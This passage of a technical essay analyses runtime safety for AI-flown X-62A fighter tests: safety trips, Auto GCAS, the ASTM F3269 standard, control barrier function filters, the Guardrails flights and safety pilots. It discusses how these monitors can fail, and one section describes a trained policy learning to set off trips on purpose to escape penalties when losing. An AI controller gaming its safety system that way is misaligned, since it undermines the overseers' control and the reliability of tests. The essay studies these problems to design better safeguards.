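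According to the brochure, engineers could change the experimental software quickly because the simulation system is "not safety-of-flight critical" and changes to it don't need extensive verification. This seems to conflict with Kohler's figure of more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. The most likely explanation is that the changed software commanded the aircraft, but the aircraft could fly safely without it.

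### What happens during a trip

Suppose a policy is chasing an opponent and pulls too hard. The signal diagram by Hobbs and colleagues and the description in The Air Current together give the sequence:

1. The sensors report a load factor close to the limit for experimental controllers. This limit is stricter than the aircraft's own.
2. The monitor compares the reading with the limit and sends a signal to a selector, which determines whose commands reach the aircraft.
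3. The selector disconnects the experimental system, including the agent, and the aircraft goes back to flying like an ordinary F-16.
4. The aircraft stabilises.
5. The safety pilot takes control, and the test point is over.

Gray, the chief test pilot and a safety pilot in ACE, found the fourth step "disconcerting". The pilot has to "almost take a breath for a second" because the situation still looks bad at first and then slowly improves. The gap between the experimental limit and the real one allows time for this delay. If engineers set the trip exactly at the structural limit, the aircraft would exceed it while the monitor was still reacting.

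Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep control for some time after they intervene, from unlatched ones, which may return it almost immediately. The X-62A's trip is latched in practice because it ends the test point, and a crew member has to re-engage the agent. An unlatched switch can *chatter*. If it takes over from a diving policy at 650 metres and returns control at 651, the policy dives again and the two controllers alternate many times a minute. Engineers can prevent this by returning control only at a much greater height, but handing control to a pilot is simpler.

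### Why the team left the trips unchanged

The upgrade gave the aircraft new computers but left its safety trips unchanged. Gray told The Air Current that leaving them alone was "hugely important" because the team was handing the aircraft to unproven agents. Calspan (2022) likewise described the unmodified safety systems as the last protection against risk in AI tests.

Leaving the trips unchanged makes engineering sense because their earlier tests still count, so the Air Force can draw on results from the late 1990s. Earlier tests of the policy don't carry over in the same way, because engineers keep retraining it. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing* credits the aircraft with 30 years of demonstrated safety protections. If the team had rewritten the monitor for the AI, they would have had to test the monitor and the policy at the same time.

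It also made the flights efficient. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that in December 2022 engineers replaced one programme's agent with the other's in minutes, and that several times the two programmes flew within hours of each other.

Gray's "low risk" rating meant that a test flight was no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. A rough formula shows how that could be true of a flight with an unproven policy. Let p be the probability that the policy heads past a limit during a flight, q the probability that the trip then fails, and s the probability that the safety pilot can't save the aircraft either. The probability of losing the aircraft this way is

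p × q × s.

Nobody could confirm a value for p, so a cautious engineer would set it to 1. With invented values of one in 1,000 for q and one in 100 for s, the aircraft would still be lost only once in 100,000 flights, so a low rating can depend entirely on q and s.

The real risk could be higher because q and s may not be independent, since a fault that defeats the trip may also mislead the pilot. It could also be higher because the trips' record comes from tests with different controllers. A learned policy that fights at the edge of the envelope may approach several limits at once, or approach one unusually fast, and older tests may contain few such cases. The Air Force could reduce this doubt by using a scripted controller to trigger the trips before giving an agent control. Hobbs and colleagues planned tests of this kind for the filter in Have Leash.

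### How high the trip must act

Unlike a load factor limit, an altitude limit can't be a single number, because the height needed for recovery depends on how the aircraft is flying. Suppose a jet is diving towards the floor at an angle γ of 45 degrees and a speed v of 250 metres per second (about 560 miles an hour), and recovers by pulling up with a load factor n of 5.

Gravity cancels one of the 5 g at the bottom of the pull-up, so about 4 g is left to bend the flight path upwards. The path is then an arc of a circle with radius

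r = v² / ((n − 1)g) = 250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 metres,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. While the aircraft goes from a 45-degree dive to level flight, it loses

r(1 − cos γ) ≈ 1,590 × 0.293 ≈ 470 metres.

If one second passes before the pull-up starts, the aircraft loses another v sin γ, or about 180 metres. The trip must therefore act about 650 metres (2,100 feet) above the floor, which is the edge of R for this dive plus the height lost during the delay.

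| Speed (m/s) | Dive angle | Lost in the pull-up | Lost in a one-second delay | Trip height above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 30° | 210 m | 130 m | 340 m |
| 250 | 45° | 470 m | 180 m | 650 m |
| 250 | 60° | 800 m | 220 m | 1,020 m |
| 350 | 45° | 910 m | 250 m | 1,160 m |

A trip with a fixed height would have to be set high enough for the last row, so it would interrupt the dive in the first row more than 800 metres higher than necessary. A better monitor continuously calculates the trip height from the speed and dive angle.

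The calculation treats gravity as if it opposed the whole pull-up, which is slightly cautious because it gives 470 metres, while the exact answer at constant speed is 450. In reality the speed would change, because gravity accelerates a diving aircraft and the drag of a hard pull slows it down. Most of the other simplifications are optimistic. If the load factor takes a second to build up, the aircraft loses about another 90 metres. If it can pull only 4 g, the pull-up takes 620 metres. If it starts upside down, it must first roll upright, losing about 180 metres for each second of rolling. The calculation also assumes a flat floor, unlike the ground around Edwards.

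The delay matters most for the X-62A, because its pilot has to complete the recovery after a trip. A one-second delay suits an automatic pull-up. But if the aircraft needs a second to stabilise and the pilot needs two more to begin pulling up, it descends 530 metres in those three seconds, and the trip has to act at about 1,000 metres.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Ordinary F-16s carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which performs this calculation and pulls the aircraft up automatically. It entered service in late 2014 after nearly three decades of research by Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots do this when they pass out under high g, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target.

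Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its position and performance and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the complex controller, and the switching rule works just as well for a person as for a neural network.

The activation heights in two rescues over Nevada are consistent with the dive calculation. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives* reports that, after the pilots had passed out, the system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one rescue and 4,000 feet in the other. If the speed was 250 metres per second and the delay was one second, those heights would correspond to dives of about 51 and 68 degrees. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

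The ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the figure on 2 December from Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, who was announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gave an older count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. Counting saves takes judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the F-22's version of the system with three saves, while Lockheed Martin credits it with only one.

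The saves are strong evidence that a simple automatic recovery works in real emergencies, but they don't give a success rate, because they leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Deliberate tests are more useful for estimating that rate, and a long record of them can build up if the recovery manoeuvre never changes.

Needless activations were a central problem in the design. A pilot attacking a ground target dives at the ground on purpose, and a system that keeps interrupting such dives is dangerous and likely to be switched off. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, therefore requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues cite another requirement, that a recovery must not harm the pilot or the aircraft.

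Needless activations are rare because the system waits until the last instant to act. In the 45-degree dive, a system that acts at 650 metres above the ground will never interrupt a pilot who plans to begin pulling up at 700, but one that acts at 1,000 would interrupt every such attack. Acting later leaves less height to allow for errors in the map or the predicted path. Pilots can also override the system.

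The X-62A's engineers could set the limits early and accept more needless trips, because a needless trip on a test flight loses only one test point. An operational aircraft flown by a policy would need a later, more precise trigger, which would require a much better model of how the aircraft recovers.

### The ASTM F3269 standard

Ground collision avoidance also led to an industry standard. Hook and Skoog recount in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* how their work on the F-16 system grew into a design for uncrewed aircraft. The FAA took an interest, and a working group at ASTM International, a standards body, wrote up the concept in 2017. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The group wrote it for uncrewed aircraft, though parts may also apply to crewed ones.

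The standard divides a system into five parts. The X-62A's trips are older than the standard but fit it fairly well:

| Part in the standard | What it does | X-62A | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job without being trusted | The agent | The pilot |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts use it | Not described publicly | Checks on the data and predictions |
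| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour | Over 200 limits | Comparison of the predicted path with the terrain |
| Switch | Changes who is in control | The selector | The link to the flight controls |
| Recovery function | Brings the aircraft to safety | The original F-16 controls, then the safety pilot | Roll level and pull 5 g |

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the rules that the working group drafted for the current edition. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. For a policy with full control of a crewed fighter, this is the highest level, but engineers can write these parts by hand and check them in the usual way.

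The other main rule concerns *coverage*. Designers list all the conditions in which the complex function is supposed to operate, and each one must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid the aircraft from operating in those conditions. In the dive example, a recovery that needs 650 metres doesn't cover a policy that is supposed to fly 45-degree dives down to 400 metres.

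The standard is also meant to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with as little new approval as possible. This suits learned policies well, since engineers could retrain one without certifying it again. But the standard specifies only an architecture and leaves the trigger heights and safety margins to the applicant, so a system can have all five parts and still switch too late.

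### When the sensors are wrong

The safety argument for switching fails if the monitor has false data. Suppose the aircraft's reported height is 300 metres too great. The policy keeps diving because its input shows plenty of room, and the monitor doesn't switch the policy off until the reading is 650 metres above the floor, which is the height a recovery uses. The aircraft is then only 350 metres above the floor, so the recovery takes it 300 metres below. The policy and the monitor fail together because their errors have the same cause. If the errors had independent causes, each occurring on one flight in 1,000, both would occur on one flight in a million, but a shared fault with the same frequency produces both on one flight in 1,000.

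The X-62A's quadruple redundancy protects well against a broken monitor channel. It would not help if all four channels received the same wrong height, because they would all produce the same wrong result. Auto GCAS is exposed to the same kind of fault because it relies on satellite positioning and its terrain map.

The input manager in the ASTM standard is supposed to catch bad data. Hook and Skoog's version checks whether measurements are consistent over time. In the 45-degree dive, the reported height should fall by about 180 metres every second, so a frozen reading would be obvious almost immediately. A constant error of 300 metres would pass this check, because the height would still change at the right rate. To detect that error, the monitor needs a second source of height, such as satellite positioning to check against the height calculated from air pressure. If the two disagree, the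 monitor may not be able to determine which is right, but it can use the lower one.

Missing data is easier to handle, since the monitor can treat it as a reason to trip. Tripping is safe only if the recovery works without that data. The F-16's own flight controls need sensors to keep the unstable aircraft flying, so some faults could affect the agent, the monitor and the backup together. But every F-16 pilot already faces that risk, and Gray's comparison was with a normal F-16 flight.

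A practice floor also provides spare altitude. If the floor is 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres) above the ground, the aircraft in this example breaks the rule against flying below it but is still more than 1,200 metres up. Auto GCAS has no such reserve because the limit it enforces is the ground itself.

### A trip close to another aircraft

Switching a policy off can be dangerous if only the policy was steering the aircraft away from another jet. Two jets meeting head-on might close at 1,640 feet per second. If the X-62A needs one second to stabilise after a trip and the pilot needs another to start turning, the jets come about 3,300 feet closer before anyone on board steers away. A trip at 3,000 feet would leave the crew no time to turn. At 9,000 feet, where the Air Force's rule ends head-on gun attacks, about 5,700 feet would remain, enough for a 4 g turn to clear the other jet by 500 feet.

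Hobbs and colleagues list no variables for the X-62A's monitor that describe another aircraft, and they assigned collision avoidance to a separate filter and the safety pilot. Under the ASTM coverage rule, close combat would therefore need another monitor or be prohibited. The standard allows a person to perform the recovery function, but a safety pilot in a dogfight also has to do the monitoring.

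The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, the counterpart of Auto GCAS for collisions between aircraft, flew on VISTA in 2015 in a formation-flying test called Have Raider. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding the other jet.

Adding such a monitor creates a new problem because two correct monitors can trigger incompatible manoeuvres. If an opponent is directly above a diving jet, pulling up avoids the ground but may cause a collision. The ASTM standard requires a single choice between them. Hook and Skoog's design makes it with a component called the "Moral Compass", which gives priority to the monitor guarding against the most serious consequences. Here it would probably prioritise avoiding the ground, because hitting it is otherwise certain and a collision is only possible. It is better to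 act earlier, while some manoeuvre still avoids both. In the Simplex argument, R has to account for every limit at once, so it shrinks whenever an opponent comes near.

### Limits that end the test too early

Engineers can make flights safer by setting trips to activate earlier, but the policy then flies for less time. Suppose trips occur at random, on average once every 20 seconds. The chance of completing a five-minute fight without a trip is e^(−15), or about one in three million. If trips average one every ten minutes, the chance is about 61%. In the first case, the team would collect hundreds of openings but almost no finished fights, and would learn very little about how the policy behaves when it is low on energy or under attack for a long time.

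One remedy is to train the policy to stay inside the limits. Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending a training episode whenever the policy would cause a trip, so that it gets no further reward. This can backfire when the policy is losing. If it would otherwise lose 5 points a step for the next 100 steps, tripping avoids a 500-point loss. The policy may learn to trip whenever an opponent gets behind it. To remove this incentive, the designers have to subtract more than 500 points for the trip itself.

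A policy that never sets off a safety trip may have learned to stay within the limits, or its tests may have been too gentle to bring it near them. To tell which, engineers would need to know how often the aircraft came close to a limit and how often the trips fired. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, but not whether the aircraft disengaged an agent automatically.

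Hobbs and colleagues did not settle how much buffer a policy needs to avoid constant trips. They proposed putting a filter inside the trip limits, so that most mistakes would lead the filter to alter one command instead of causing a trip that switches the policy off for the rest of the test.

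## Geofences and altitude floors that correct commands

Hobbs and colleagues hoped that Have Leash would be the first flight of a safety filter on a full-scale aircraft. In September 2024, engineers from the Guardrails project flew a safety filter on the X-62A, with a human pilot rather than a neural network giving the commands. They say the filter formally guarantees safe behaviour, but the strength of that guarantee depends on what the mathematics assumes about the aircraft.

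### Safe sets and the barrier condition

A function h(x) represents the limit, where x is again the aircraft's state. The function is positive when the aircraft is within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a floor of 5,000 feet, h is the altitude in feet minus 5,000.

Because an aircraft can be within a limit but already unable to stay there, the filter has to keep it in a smaller safe set S, which contains only states from which some available control keeps h from ever becoming negative. Engineers call S *forward invariant* under a controller if

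x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for every t ≥ 0,

which means that an aircraft that starts in S never leaves it.

One way to make a set forward invariant is to limit how fast the margin h can shrink. A *control barrier function* is an h for which the aircraft always has a command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designers choose. The margin can then shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), which gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it.

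Suppose for simplicity that a policy directly commands the rate of descent, and that γ is 0.1 per second. The jet may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the floor, up to 20 feet per second at 200 feet, and not at all at the floor. If it starts at 1,000 feet and always descends at the maximum rate, it will be 368 feet above the floor after ten seconds and 50 feet above it after thirty. A larger γ lets the jet approach the floor faster, but it then has to level off more sharply.

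The filter looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the policy's command:

minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

If the policy's command meets the condition, the filter doesn't change it. If the policy commands a descent of 300 feet per second at 1,000 feet above the floor, the filter reduces it to 100. When there are several controls, the designers give each one a weight to define the "closest" command, because a degree per second of roll is not comparable with a unit of thrust. With only one condition, a short formula gives the corrected command, and a flight computer can evaluate it almost instantly.

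### Why distance to the fence is not enough

A geofence is harder to handle than the descent example, where the command changed h directly. No command immediately changes how fast a jet is approaching a geofence, because the jet has to bank before its path curves.

In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is R = V² / (g tan φ). At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, this gives

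R = 200² / (9.81 × 1.73) ≈ 2,350 metres.

A jet flying straight at a fence 2,000 metres away will therefore cross it, even if it starts this turn immediately. Another jet might be only 100 metres from the fence but in no danger, because it is flying parallel to it. A filter that used only distance would treat the second jet as being at greater risk.

A better margin subtracts the distance that the turn will use up. If the jet is d metres from the fence and its path makes an angle χ with it, the margin is

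h = d − R(1 − cos χ).

| Angle between path and fence | Distance used in turning away |
|---|---|
| 90° (straight at it) | 2,350 m |
| 60° | 1,180 m |
| 30° | 320 m |
| 10° | 40 m |
| 0° (parallel) | 0 m |

These figures assume that the jet is already banked. If a jet flying straight at the fence needs two seconds to roll into the turn, it uses another 400 metres. Banking to 75 degrees would shrink the radius to about 1,090 metres, but the jet would have to pull 3.9 g instead of 2 g.

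### A filter on a simulated X-62A

Tamas Molnar, Hobbs and four other researchers tried several choices of h in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, the 2024 simulation study. They began with a simplified aircraft that had to avoid another aircraft and stay behind a fence. Their first margin for the fence combined distance with speed:

h = d − 15 + 10v,

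where v is the speed away from the fence in metres per second, so it is negative when the aircraft is approaching. To keep h positive, the aircraft has to stay at least ten seconds away from a line 15 metres short of the fence.

The filter satisfied this rule by slowing the aircraft until it stopped in mid-air in front of the fence. The simplified model has no minimum speed, so stopping was mathematically safe, but a real jet would have stalled long before. The filter did not turn the aircraft because thrust and pitch change the velocity directly, while roll changes it only after the aircraft has banked. Roll had no immediate effect on h, so the formula never used it. The proof was correct, but the specification allowed something that no jet can do, which makes this a failure of validation.

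Molnar and colleagues fixed the problem by calculating the turn rate r_s that would keep the aircraft safe and subtracting a penalty for any difference from its actual turn rate r:

h_new = h − (r_s − r)² / (2μ),

where μ sets the size of the penalty. Rolling changes r, so the filter could now use it. In the next simulation, the aircraft had to avoid another aircraft and two fences. It accelerated, climbed and turned left to miss the other aircraft, then turned right and flew along the fences. From the starting positions and speeds in the study, the two aircraft would have collided after 25 seconds without the filter.

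The team combined the three limits into one margin with a smooth formula that always gives a value lower than the smallest of the three. With their settings, the formula could understate the true margin by up to about 157 metres. That error is on the safe side, but it makes the filter intervene earlier than necessary.

They then tried the filter on a much more detailed model of the X-62A. Engineers had built this model by fitting equations to flight data from many conditions and joining the results. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the simulated jet towards another aircraft. The filter changed the network's throttle, roll and load factor commands, and the jet avoided the collision. This was encouraging because the filter did its calculations with the simplified model. The team do not report a run of the detailed model with the filter off. They say the situation required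 an evasive manoeuvre, and a network trained to hold its heading would probably not have made one.

The test also covered only collision avoidance, not the fences. The network's task was to fly with its wings level at a set height, heading and speed, so unlike a dogfighting policy, it had no reason to get close to the other aircraft. The proof assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command, however large. The simulation would have stopped if the jet had exceeded its limits on angle of attack, load factor, speed or control surface movement, and the team adjusted the filter until the jet stayed within them. This shows that the limits held in that run, but not that they always will.

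A dogfight would be much harder for this filter. In the simpler simulations, the other aircraft flew in a straight line, and the margin included ten seconds' worth of closing speed. If an opponent flying alongside turned towards the jet at 9 g, the closing speed would rise by about 88 metres per second within one second, so h would fall by about 880 metres. A filter would have to allow for the hardest turn the opponent could make, which would probably keep the jets too far apart for a dogfight.

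### Predicting an escape

To limit commands, Guardrails instead has its computer repeatedly predict what would happen if the aircraft immediately began an escape manoeuvre. This manoeuvre, flown by the *backup controller*, is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. It takes the aircraft away from the fence and, by holding altitude, avoids the floor and the ceiling.

Let φ(τ, x) be the predicted state τ seconds after the aircraft begins the escape from state x. The margin is the smaller of two numbers:

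h_I(x) = min { smallest h(φ(τ, x)) for 0 ≤ τ ≤ T, h_b(φ(T, x)) }.

The first is the smallest margin during the escape. The second is positive if, by time T, the aircraft has reached the *backup set*, a small set of states in which the backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. For Guardrails, these are the states in which the aircraft has finished its turn. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, a half-circle takes about 37 seconds, so the prediction has to extend at least that far ahead.

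If h_I is zero or more, the aircraft can escape without exceeding its command limits. The engineers can therefore check whether a state is in the safe set without calculating the whole set in advance, which is impractical for a model with as many variables as an aircraft's. As with a switching monitor, the set is based on only one escape manoeuvre, in this case a level turn. If that turn would not keep a jet out of a restricted area, the jet's state is outside the safe set even if it could escape by climbing over the area.

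This backup set suits a single straight fence, because an aircraft that flies directly away from the fence will never cross it. In an enclosed area, the same aircraft would eventually reach the other side. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a backup controller that circles indefinitely, and proves that the circles never cross the fence in its model.

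Guardrails then blends the pilot's command with the backup controller's:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

The h in this rule is the predicted margin h_I, λ is the backup controller's share of control, and β sets how close to the limit the backup controller takes over. Singletary and colleagues, who developed Guardrails, do not give the β they used. With β = 2, the shares would be:

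| Margin h | Backup controller's share |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0 | 100% |

Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards the fence, and the backup controller commands 10 degrees per second away from it. At a margin of 1, the aircraft rolls towards the fence at about 33 degrees per second. At a margin of 0.1, it rolls away at about 1 degree per second, although the pilot's command has not changed.

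The aircraft would have to reach a margin of exactly zero before it could leave the safe set. At zero margin, the backup controller has full control and keeps the aircraft inside the set. As with switching, this works for any pilot or policy, except that the desired commands must not jump when the state changes very slightly.

Blending also takes less computing than optimising to find the closest safe command. For the aircraft model's eight variables, van Wijk and colleagues' figures imply that blending requires solving eight equations of motion for each prediction. The optimisation requires solving 72, because it must also calculate how a small change in the present state would alter the whole escape. The researchers add that certification rules may exclude software that has to solve a large optimisation problem in flight.

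The method had already worked on a small drone. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) used braking to a hover as the backup manoeuvre and ran the filter 400 times a second on a 10-gram computer. In one test, a pilot flew at a virtual wall at 104 kilometres an hour, and the drone began to brake 15 metres away and stopped 1.7 metres short. In another, the pilot stopped sending commands 70 metres up, and the falling drone recovered 1.8 metres above the ground.

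An earlier version of the drone filter, tested only in simulation, tended to get stuck near the limit if the model was inaccurate or a disturbance was large. If the drone stopped right at the limit, the backup controller had nearly full control and the pilot could not fly away. The team therefore made the backup manoeuvre move the drone back from the limit. They also divided the margin by the closing speed, so that the filter could act early at high speed without being too restrictive at low speed. Guardrails similarly converts distance from the fence into time. At 200 metres per second, a jet 1,000 metres away has five seconds if it is flying straight at the fence, but 29 seconds if its path is at 10 degrees to the fence.

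### The Guardrails flights

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails at Edwards between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in March 2026. They flew 14 test points in five flights and report success at every one. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Andrew Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops products from this research, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the tests.

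The paper's introduction mentions supervising both "human pilots and AI-based flight controllers", but the flights tested only a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. That is a demanding test, but a learned policy could cause problems that a person wouldn't. For example, it might reverse its commands many times a second, which could make the aircraft oscillate even if it never crossed a limit.

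The simplest test limited the load factor to between 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick and demanded far more than 4 g, Guardrails capped the command at 4 g, without using a barrier function or a predicted escape. One purpose was to prevent safety trips, which is the role Hobbs and colleagues had in mind for a filter.

The measured load factor still went over the limit by a fraction of a g. This did not endanger an aircraft that can pull 9 g, but a test point could count as a "success" even when the aircraft slightly exceeded the limit.

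For the altitude test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. The backup controller's share of control never reached 100%, and it fell quickly when the pilot turned back from a limit.

In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the fence. Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but the backup controller had nearly all the control and the aircraft stayed on the permitted side.

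Other test points combined the limits. In one, the pilot approached the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down, so that the aircraft would reach the fence and the floor at about the same time. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded 1 to 3 g, which turned it away from the fence and stopped the descent. In a separate ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the fence, floor and load factor limits, and the aircraft never crossed the fence or the floor.

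Combining limits is difficult because turning away from a fence and pulling up from a floor use the same load factor. At a bank of 60 degrees, a 4 g pull provides 2 g of upward force (4 × cos 60°). Supporting the aircraft takes 1 g of that, leaving 1 g to stop a descent. In one of the combined tests, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees, where a 4 g pull provides only 1.04 g of upward force and leaves almost nothing to stop a descent. If each limit had a separate filter, one could command a turn that left the aircraft unable to stay above the floor. Guardrails avoids this by using the smallest of all the margins and checking one escape manoeuvre against every limit.

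When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft oscillated gently up and down near it. As the aircraft approached the limit, the backup controller gained a larger share of control and pushed it back. That share then fell, and the pilot could push towards the limit again. Singletary and colleagues say a blending rule that gave the backup controller more control near the limit would reduce the oscillation, but they chose not to use one because they wanted the pilot to keep enough control.

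Van Wijk and colleagues, who include two of the Guardrails developers, propose choosing the smallest λ, the backup controller's share of the command, that satisfies the barrier condition, instead of reading λ from a fixed curve. If the pilot's command falls 2 units short of the condition and switching fully to the backup command would add 8 units, λ is 2/8, or 25%. In a simulation at 200 metres per second, ordinary blending made the aircraft roll back and forth along the fence, while the new rule let the aircraft fly smoothly beside it.

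The drone study had found the opposite in a simulation of an inverted pendulum. Blending was smooth, but the filter that chose the closest safe command oscillated because of numerical errors when the designers tuned it to approach the limit quickly. Oscillation therefore depends on the tuning and the system as well as the type of filter.

The Guardrails team also found that the filter began to intervene relatively far from the floor, and that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. They suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent the speed losses. They also leave avoiding other aircraft to future work, so the flights did not test the limit that matters most in a dogfight.

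### What the guarantee assumes

Guardrails relies on a theorem that, roughly stated, an aircraft will never leave the safe set if it behaves as the model predicts, starts in the safe set and has a working backup controller. The proof is sound, but the result applies to a real F-16 only if its premises hold.

The easiest premise to satisfy is that the aircraft starts in the safe set. In the altitude test, for example, it started more than 1,000 feet from either limit.

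The theorem assumes that the backup controller keeps the aircraft in the backup set forever. Singletary and colleagues describe a controller "that could achieve a similar result", but they leave out the details of the one that flew, which they tuned using simulations and pilots' comments. Outside readers therefore can't check this assumption for the actual software, although a level turn followed by flight away from the fence is a sensible choice.

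The margin is supposed to cover every moment of the predicted escape, but van Wijk and colleagues explain that in practice computers enforce such conditions only at separate points along the path. The gaps between points are probably harmless in a smooth turn. If the points are half a second apart, a jet flying at 200 metres per second travels 100 metres between them. On a circle with a radius of 2,350 metres, the path bulges only about half a metre (100² / (8 × 2,350)) outside the straight line between two points, which a modest buffer would cover.

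A more serious assumption is that the aircraft responds to commands as the model predicts. The model treats the aircraft as a point and assumes that its load factor moves steadily towards the commanded value without overshooting it. If that were true, limiting the command to 4 g would keep the load factor at or below 4 g. The measured overshoots show that it was not quite true. Singletary and colleagues attribute them to the simplified model of how the aircraft carries out commands, and suggest adding a margin or using a better model. For instance, if the overshoot never exceeded 0.3 g, limiting the command to 3.7 g would keep the load factor at or below 4 g.

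The model also leaves out wind, which can push an aircraft over a fence during a turn that would be safe in still air. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, a jet flying straight at the fence takes about 18 seconds to turn parallel to it. If a wind of 20 metres per second is blowing towards the fence, the jet ends up about 380 metres closer to it than the model predicts. The filter makes a new prediction from the measured position many times a second, so it accounts for drift that has already happened and turns the jet harder if it can. But each new prediction also assumes still air, so the filter keeps overestimating the room the jet has left.

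The equations also leave out changes in airspeed. The turn radius grows with the square of the speed, so a jet that speeds up by 10% while descending needs a radius 21% larger, or about 500 metres more in this example. Slowing down, as happened in the flights, makes the turn tighter but also reduces the load factor the wings can produce before they stall. The aircraft might then be unable to hold its altitude in a steep turn, and the backup manoeuvre would fail.

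Finally, the filter needs accurate measurements, just as a safety trip does.

Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their assurances depend on the model, but say that aerospace engineers normally design controllers with simplified models because a full aircraft model is too complicated and uncertain. They also cite research showing that barrier functions based on simple models can provide "practical" guarantees for the full system. Engineers have used this approach on drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots, sometimes with models much cruder than the one in Guardrails.

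The theory behind this reply allows the aircraft to follow its commands imperfectly, as long as the error shrinks fast enough. The 2024 simulation study proves a result of this kind for a filter that commands a safe velocity. The aircraft stays within its position limits if its starting margin satisfies

h ≥ E / (2σ(k − γ)).

E measures how far the aircraft's velocity is from the commanded velocity, k is the rate at which the flight controller reduces E, and σ is an extra allowance for error in the filter. k must be larger than γ, so with γ = 0.1 per second, the controller must reduce E by more than about 10% a second. A larger error requires a larger starting margin.

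This is a good reply because it replaces the false premise that the model is exact with one that engineers can test. But someone still has to show that the X-62A follows its commands this closely in all the conditions where the filter will operate. Singletary and colleagues do not publish a bound on how far the aircraft departs from its commands, and success with drones and walking robots doesn't establish one for a jet. For now, the guarantee is proven only for the model, and the 14 test points are evidence that the model was close enough to the aircraft in the conditions tested.

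Newer filters include some of the missing effects in the proof. In *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024) call existing methods inadequate for disturbances the model leaves out. Their filter surrounds the predicted escape with a tube that widens over time and requires the whole tube to stay within the limits. They tested it in simulation on a simple moving object and a rotating spacecraft. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds an estimate of the disturbance during operation and allows for errors in it. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with uncertain model parameters and proves, for one example, that the backup set works for every parameter value in a given range.

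Engineers using these methods still have to set a limit on the uncertainty, and a more cautious limit leaves the policy less room to manoeuvre. If the filter in the turning example could not measure the wind, it would have to start the escape about 380 metres further from the fence, even on a calm day, to allow for a wind of 20 metres per second.

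## The safety pilot as a monitor

Neither the Guardrails flights nor the published lists of the X-62A's safety trips covered avoiding other aircraft, so in a dogfight the people on board were largely responsible for it. Hobbs and colleagues call the safety pilot "the last line of safety", and their plan for Have Leash included buffer space so that a pilot could still recover if the test broke a limit. A safety pilot is in effect another part of the safety system, with inputs, a response time and typical ways of failing.

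### What the pilots could see and do

Before the dogfights, two pilots flew aboard the X-62A and switched between agents to evaluate them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They could look out of the window, read the instruments and feel the aircraft move. Software from Johns Hopkins APL linked the agent, the simulated weapons and the training rules, and the laboratory says this gave the pilots and the ground team "clear situational awareness".

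The safety pilots could disengage the agent at any moment, and Kohler describes this ability as independent. It has to be, because if a disengage request passed through the agent's own software, a crash there could disable both the agent and the means of stopping it.

The pilot also needs information that is independent of the agent's, because a cockpit display that uses the same data link will repeat the link's errors. The view out of the window doesn't depend on the link, but distance is hard to judge by eye, especially in haze or when a wing blocks the view of the other jet.

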